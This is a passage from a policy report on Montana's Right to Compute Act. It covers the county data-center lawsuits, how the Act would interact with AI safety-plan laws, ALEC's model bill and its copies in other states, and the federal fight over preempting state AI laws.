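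Still, the Act did not stop the petition. The county sued on the ground that the measure exceeded its statutory authority, according to KXLF's *Broadview citizens still pursuing to have voters approve data centers*. Its lawyers relied on *Treasure County v. Edlund*, in which the Montana Supreme Court rejected a citizens' initiative on wind farms. The judge ruled against the organizers because they had missed the signature deadline after county officials gave them the wrong date, according to KXLF's *Judge rules deadline has passed for signatures*. In October the commissioners voted to sue again, over a new initiative that would make the county disclose its communications with the data-center industry, according to Tollefson's *Yellowstone County sues over initiative aimed at Quantica data center* (2026). Montana counties had limited power over data centers for reasons unrelated to the Act,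 and accounts that blame it alone exaggerate its effect.

### Would a safety-plan law survive?

In 2025, California passed SB 53, which requires developers of the most capable AI models to publish plans for preventing catastrophic misuse. Some of the Right to Compute Act's supporters would oppose a similar law in Montana. In slides for a legislative committee that November, the Abundance Institute (2025) listed SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act among state policies "not to follow." That is policy advice, however, and does not settle whether the Right to Compute Act would be an obstacle to such a law.

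The state could first argue that the law does not restrict anyone's use of a computer, because a developer that has to publish a plan can still train and sell its model. This argument would be weaker if the developer could not release the model until it had published the plan, because the plan would then be a "condition" of use. The state could also point out that section 3 refers to "citizens'" rights, while most of these developers are companies based outside Montana.

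If a court applied the test anyway, the state would have a good chance of passing it. Preventing mass casualties is clearly an interest of the highest order in protecting the public, and the Act's list of compelling interests is open-ended. One listed example is a risk management policy, although only for AI that controls critical infrastructure. Publishing a plan is also among the mildest duties a state could impose, and this one would apply to only a few companies. The state would need evidence that the danger exists and that publication would help reduce it. A requirement to get a license before training a large model would be much harder to defend.

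The safety-plan law would probably prevail in a direct conflict with the Act because it would be later and more specific. Legislators could remove most of the doubt by writing that the law applies "notwithstanding" the right to compute. Developers might still challenge it under the First Amendment as compelled speech, but they could do that in any state. The Act is therefore a much greater threat to a county's data-center ban than to a state law on AI safety. It would affect the safety law mainly in committee, where opponents could argue that the bill undermines a right that Montana was the first state to recognize.

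### Other AI laws and the next session

The legislature that passed the Act also regulated AI. House Bill 178 limits how state and local governments may use it. The bill bans using AI to manipulate people's behavior and requires human review of some decisions. These limits are consistent with the Act, which protects private use of computers but doesn't give government agencies a right to use them as they please. Legislators also required disclosure of some deepfakes in election campaigns. The Act itself lists deceptive synthetic content among the dangers that justify regulation.

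Zolnikov's law on neural data is a harder case. It extends the state's genetic privacy law to information about brain activity, so it restricts what companies may do with data on their own computers. A company could argue that this restriction must pass the strict test. A court would probably interpret the two laws as compatible, since the same senator sponsored both in the same session and is unlikely to have meant one to cancel the other. These laws show that the Act's drafters did not regard it as a ban on AI regulation. They are weaker evidence of how it will affect future bills, because legislators wrote them before anyone had seen the Act in practice.

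The legislature also ordered a study of AI in a resolution, HJ 4. According to the Montana Legislature's *HJ4 and Preliminary Study Outline*, the study was to assess the risks and benefits of AI for state agencies and for residents' jobs, privacy and legal rights. The energy and technology committee considered several versions of the study. According to the Montana Legislature's *2025-26 Draft Work Plan Decision Matrix* (2025), the most ambitious would have produced a code of ethics for agencies and a bill of rights for citizens. The least ambitious included a review of existing Montana law and needed about a seventh of one employee's time. The resolution set a deadline of September 15, 2026. The HJ 4 entry in the Montana Legislature's *Studies* lists only sessions in July and November 2025, so it is unclear what the committee concluded.

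Data centers are likely to get more attention than HJ 4 in the 2027 session. The state Democratic Party voted in June to support a two-year moratorium on them, according to the Missoula Current. Josh Slotnick, a Missoula County commissioner, expects the legislature to move in the other direction. He told supporters of the county's pause that they would have to make their case again in Helena. Drew quotes him as saying legislators there have "a proud tradition of undoing what Missoula County has done."

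## Copies in other states and the fight over federal preemption

While Montana's counties were working out what the Act allowed, legislators in at least four other states introduced measures based on the same idea. None appears to have become law. Meanwhile, Congress considered barring states from enforcing most of their AI laws. Many of the groups that promote the right to compute supported this proposal, but at least two Montana Republicans who had voted for the Act opposed it.

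### ALEC's model bill

The Act has spread to other states mainly through the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a nonprofit founded in 1973. According to the Center for Public Integrity, ALEC brings conservative lawmakers and private-sector members together to draft model policies for state legislatures.

ALEC members approved the Right to Compute Act at their annual meeting in Indianapolis in July 2025, three months after Montana's governor signed the original. According to ALEC, close to 500 state lawmakers attended, and the bill was one of 44 model policies that its board finalized afterwards. Another was the Private Property Restoration Act, which would make courts examine zoning rules as strictly as they examine limits on speech. A state that adopted both would give a data-center developer two grounds for challenging a zoning rule. In March 2026, ALEC featured the right to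 compute in a guide containing seven model policies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026).

Most of ALEC's model text is Montana's wording with the state's name removed. It has the same preamble, definition of computational resources and four examples of a compelling government interest. It also has the same ungrammatical clause about infringing "citizens' fundamental rights," so in a state that copies the model, it will also be unclear whether challengers must first show a burden on property or speech.

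The main difference is that the model has no equivalent of section 4 of the Act, which requires whoever runs critical infrastructure with a critical AI system to write a risk management policy. Such policies appear only in the model's list of compelling interests, so a state that adopted the model could add the requirement later and defend it easily. The model also leaves out Montana's definitions of "artificial intelligence system" and "critical infrastructure facility," although the remaining example uses both terms.

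ALEC's model bill contains essentially the same right as Montana's act but omits the safety rule, although an article on the R Street Institute's site calls the two texts "essentially identical." Montana's bill had a shutdown requirement in January 2025, but from February it required only a written policy. By August, the model had neither. Its preamble still mentions industry leaders' fear that powerful computing may endanger public health and safety, but the model imposes no duty in response.

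The Frontier Institute helped produce the text that ALEC copied, but its part in ALEC's decision is unclear. Boeh (2025) wrote in *Montana Leads the Way on Digital Liberty. Will South Carolina Follow?* that the institute "had a hand in the drafting" of Montana's bill, and Barkley and Chinault, in *Right to Compute Explained*, credit Tanner Avery and his colleagues with the law. Neither piece describes how the bill reached ALEC, and ALEC credits no one in its summary of the model. The institute or Zolnikov may have proposed the bill to ALEC, but ALEC could also have copied the public statute without their help.

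### New Hampshire's two attempts

New Hampshire first tried to put the right in its constitution. In January 2025, Republican representative Keith Ammon introduced a proposed amendment, CACR 6. Boeh reports that Ammon compared the right to "the freedom of the press or the Second Amendment."

The amendment's text differed a good deal from Montana's. The version Taylor Barkley quoted in an article attached to the Abundance Institute's *Support for H.B. 392* (2025) declared that the right to use computation resources "shall not be infringed," then barred "discriminatory rates, restrictions, or limitations that unreasonably burden this right." It did not mention lawful purposes, a compelling interest, or the least restrictive means, although Lee and Castro write in *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations* that the amendment required the last two. A court could have read "unreasonably"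 as a much easier test for the government to pass than a compelling interest requirement.

A constitutional amendment would have bound the legislature, unlike an ordinary statute such as Montana's. It was also much harder to pass, because it needed both the legislature's approval and a supermajority of voters in November 2026. The House killed it before it reached the voters, according to Barkley and Chinault.

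Ammon returned in 2026 with HB 1124, an ordinary bill much closer to Montana's. The New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *HB1124 (2026) Compare Changes* (2026) shows that the bill's findings base the right on property, free expression and privacy. New Hampshire's constitution expressly protects privacy. Montana's does too, but the Montana Act does not rely on it. Adding privacy might have helped someone who wanted to run an AI model at home without telling the state.

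ALEC lobbied for New Hampshire's HB 1124 in both chambers. In *New Hampshire HB1124, relative to the right to compute*, Morabito (2026) told the House committee that the bill built on the model and was not a "blank check" for illegal conduct. Ammon had an AI tool give audio testimony. The committee approved the bill 15–0 on March 3, and the House passed it by voice vote on March 11, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026). ALEC's lobbying affiliate called the House vote unanimous, although voice votes are not counted.

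The Senate was less willing to pass the bill. Its Judiciary Committee heard it on April 21 and voted 5–0 to refer it to interim study, which lets a committee keep studying a bill without passing it. The full Senate agreed by voice vote on May 14. Citizens Count's *Protect right to own and use computing resources* (2026) lists it among bills that did not become law, so supporters will have to introduce a new one.

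The docket gives no reason for the Senate's decision. Public opposition may have contributed. Cornerstone Action's *relative to the right to compute* (2026) counts 96 submissions against the bill, 11 in favor and one neutral. People choose whether to send a submission, so the count is weak evidence of public opinion. It also does not separate submissions for the House hearing from those for the Senate hearing. If most of the objections arrived in January, a House committee had already seen them when it voted 15–0 for the bill.

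### Ohio, South Carolina, Idaho and South Dakota

Ohio's HB 392, by Republican representatives Tex Fischer and Steve Demetriou, keeps the risk management duty that ALEC dropped. According to its long title, in the Ohio Legislature's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*, the bill would limit "further regulation of ..." and require risk management policies for critical infrastructure under AI control.

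Ohio's version identifies its targets more directly than Montana's Act. One provision bars state agencies and local governments from limiting how people lawfully build, own or run computing tools without a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule. A state statute can control those bodies, whereas Montana's Act also covers the legislature, which can override it. Ohio's version also avoids Montana's confusing clause about fundamental rights.

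Barkley supported the bill before an Ohio House committee in October 2025 but asked for two changes. He wanted Ohio to adopt Montana's definition of a compelling interest, because he feared officials could stretch the bill's looser wording to cover almost any restriction made "in the name of safety or convenience." He also wanted a section explaining how citizens and companies could dispute violations, from informal talks with regulators to formal appeals. Montana's Act has no such section, and its first known plaintiff had to go straight to court. By March 2026 the committee had not sent the bill to the full House.

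South Carolina's H. 4657 also keeps the risk-policy duty. The title printed by the South Carolina General Assembly lists that duty before the limit on government restrictions. In August 2025, the Palmetto Promise Institute, the think tank for which Boeh wrote, urged the state to follow Montana. Three representatives filed the bill that December, and it went to the House committee on labor, commerce and industry. LegiPlex's *South Carolina House Bill H4657* (2026) still listed it as introduced in June 2026, after the regular session had ended.

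Idaho's SB 1067 is older than the Act and narrower in that it concerns only AI. It would have barred the state, its cities and its counties from passing or applying laws that interfere with building, training or using AI. According to Lee and Castro, the bill treated computation as a form of personal expression and AI as a "general-purpose technology" that should not face special rules. The Senate sent it to the State Affairs Committee on February 10, 2025, and it stalled there.

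Gizmodo, relying on another outlet's report, also listed South Dakota among the states considering a right to compute, but any bill introduced there drew little attention. In March 2026, the state enacted limits on data centers whose peak demand is at least 10 megawatts. These centers must avoid overburdening local water supplies and pay for the electrical infrastructure they require, according to South Dakota Searchlight's *Data center restrictions signed into South Dakota law after push for incentives* (2026). Lawmakers had already rejected incentives for the industry. A right-to-compute law would not have stopped the legislature from setting those limits, but it would have made similar rules harder for a county to defend.

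Montana is probably still the only state with a right-to-compute law. In April 2026, ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* (2026) told senators that New Hampshire would be the second. The state Senate shelved the bill a month later, and most state legislatures finish their regular sessions by summer. Campaigners are still looking for new sponsors, and the Mackinac Center's *Right to Compute moves forward in other states* urges Michigan to pursue similar legislation.

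Some of this promotion has cited a safeguard that Montana dropped. Boeh told South Carolinians that the law required override mechanisms and annual reviews. Lee and Castro wrote that human operators must be able to take control in an emergency. The article Barkley gave Ohio's committee praised a "human-in-the-loop" rule that Montana's senators had removed three weeks before he published the article and eight months before he submitted it. A legislator relying on these descriptions would think Montana had balanced a broad right with a real shutdown duty.

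### The federal moratorium

In the spring of 2025, Congress considered a much more powerful measure, a ten-year ban on states enforcing AI laws. The House passed it on May 22 as part of the budget bill. The R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains that the ban would also have covered cities and counties, and that it applied to laws that specifically target AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems.

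Senators then made compliance with the ban a condition for receiving federal broadband money. The Senate's parliamentarian wanted the text to make clear that states refusing to comply would risk only $500 million in new money. Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium* describes an exemption in this version for laws that aim to "remove legal impediments" to deploying AI or that make licenses and permits easier to get. Generally applicable laws would also have survived, according to MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back*.

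The core of Montana's Act would almost certainly have qualified, because section 3 restricts governments rather than AI, covers every kind of computing, and aims to remove legal obstacles. The risk-policy duty in section 4 was less likely to qualify, because it applies only to AI and imposes a requirement on its users. Since the Act names no enforcer, Montana would have lost little in practice. ALEC's model lacks that duty and would not have had this problem.

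The moratorium, a federal ban on laws about AI systems, would not have replaced the Act either. It probably would not have covered a county ban on data centers, which regulates land and buildings, but the Act clearly covers one. The moratorium would have been most useful to AI developers who objected to rules in states such as California and Colorado, where Montana's law has no force.

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the provision. Thom Tillis of North Carolina was the only senator who voted to keep it (Loesel, 2025, *The Senate Flashed a Yellow Light on AI*). President Trump signed the rest of the bill three days later (McDermott Will & Emery, *No state AI law moratorium in One Big Beautiful Bill Act*).

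### Supporting both kinds of law

Someone whose main aim is less regulation of AI can consistently support both a state right to compute and a federal ban on state AI laws, even though the ban would take away the states' freedom to make their own policy, which a state right to compute depends on. Lee and Castro, who recommend Montana's law to other states, say that such laws "do not negate the need for a federal moratorium."

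A state can protect computing only from its own governments. Most developers sell the same model everywhere, so a strict rule in a large state can change what is available in Montana. Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a letter to Congress dated January 28, warned that a few states could set "de facto national standards." It asked for temporary preemption of certain state AI laws while Congress wrote national rules, and its signatories said existing laws and federal agencies would continue to protect the public.

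The letter's 43 signatories included several prominent supporters of the right to compute. Thierer signed for the R Street Institute, and the Abundance Institute, the James Madison Institute and the Mackinac Center also signed. So did the Goldwater Institute, which now represents CubCloud against Missoula. That same month, Americans for Prosperity's *AI Policy Reform Playbook* (2026) recommended Montana's Act to state legislators. The playbook misstates the Act's test as a duty to prove a "legitimate interest" in regulating computation, but the Act requires a compelling interest.

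The Frontier Institute did not sign, though a different organization, Frontiers of Freedom, did. The institute does not seem to have taken a public position on preemption elsewhere. Its absence is weak evidence of disagreement, since the organizers may never have asked it to sign, and ALEC did not sign either. Cotton appeared on Frazier and Cotton's podcast two months later, but the advertised subject was why other states might follow Montana, which is compatible with either view of federal power.

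### Objections from Montana

Some of the institute's allies in the legislature opposed the moratorium more openly. On June 26, 2025, Senator Barry Usher of Montana joined seven other Republican state lawmakers at a press conference against it. Their main argument was that, under the Constitution, states are supposed to try out different policies and Congress can learn from the results. Usher had voted for the Act earlier that year, as had every other Montana senator.

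Representative Brandon Guffey of South Carolina spoke at the same event. He warned that children would die if states could not regulate AI, and promised to pass AI regulations "just to challenge it in court" if the moratorium passed. Six months later he was the lead sponsor of South Carolina's right-to-compute bill. The bill can be reconciled with his earlier position because it treats protecting the public as a reason to regulate and leaves the decision with the state. Guffey's purpose was very different from that of supporters who wanted Congress to stop states from regulating at all.

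Braxton Mitchell, a Montana representative who had also voted for the Act, had introduced the Montana Legislature's *House Bill No. 178* (2025), which limits how governments in the state use AI. Zolnikov co-sponsored it. Mitchell said he supported "99%" of the federal budget bill but objected that the moratorium would undermine his law and leave people less protected against surveillance and censorship.

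Zolnikov's view is less clear. AiNews' *Big Beautiful Bill Would Block State AI Regulation for 10 Years* quotes him calling the situation "kind of a Catch-22" and complaining about Congress, "They don't want states to do it. They refuse to do it." He seems frustrated that Congress would neither regulate AI nor let states do so, but he doesn't clearly oppose preemption in these remarks.

The quotation calls for some caution because its original source is unknown. It appears in AiNews, a newsletter, and an editor's note says ChatGPT helped with the research and writing. The article quotes an email that Mitchell sent "on Wednesday" without naming the recipient, which suggests that both remarks came from an unidentified earlier news report. The newsletter also gets the number of Mitchell's bill wrong. The quotation does fit Zolnikov's record as a sponsor of state privacy laws.

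Opinion in the region was divided. Business leaders from Montana, Idaho and Washington wrote to Congress in favor of the moratorium, arguing that a patchwork of state rules would help the largest technology companies and badly hurt smaller ones, according to Western Montana News' *Mountain West Leaders to Congress*. *Federal AI Power Grab Could End State Protections for Kids and Workers*, from the Heritage Foundation, a national conservative group, sided with the states and cited Montana as one of those building their own legal frameworks.

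### Later federal proposals

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, attributes the 99–1 defeat partly to drafting flaws and procedural trouble, and says preemption remained a top priority for the AI industry and the Trump administration. Supporters tried to attach it to the annual defense bill in November 2025 and failed.

Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order on December 11, 2025, he told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. He also threatened to withhold broadband money from some states. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration still has to win its cases or persuade Congress. Montana's Act is an unlikely target, since it makes AI harder to regulate. The order also called for a proposed federal law, with exceptions for state rules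 on child safety, data-center infrastructure and governments' own use of AI. The last exception would protect Mitchell's law.

In June 2026 a bipartisan pair of House members released a narrower proposal, the draft Great American AI Act. It would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks and bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Congress does not appear to have enacted it.

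The federal draft would have almost no effect on Montana's Act, because the Act's Section 3 does not target model development and its risk-policy duty falls on people who use AI to run infrastructure. The draft would restrict Montana's future laws more. A state law like California's, which requires developers to publish safety plans, could probably coexist with the right to compute, but the draft might block it for three years. Developers would have federal duties instead, and Montana's right to compute would be no defense against them.
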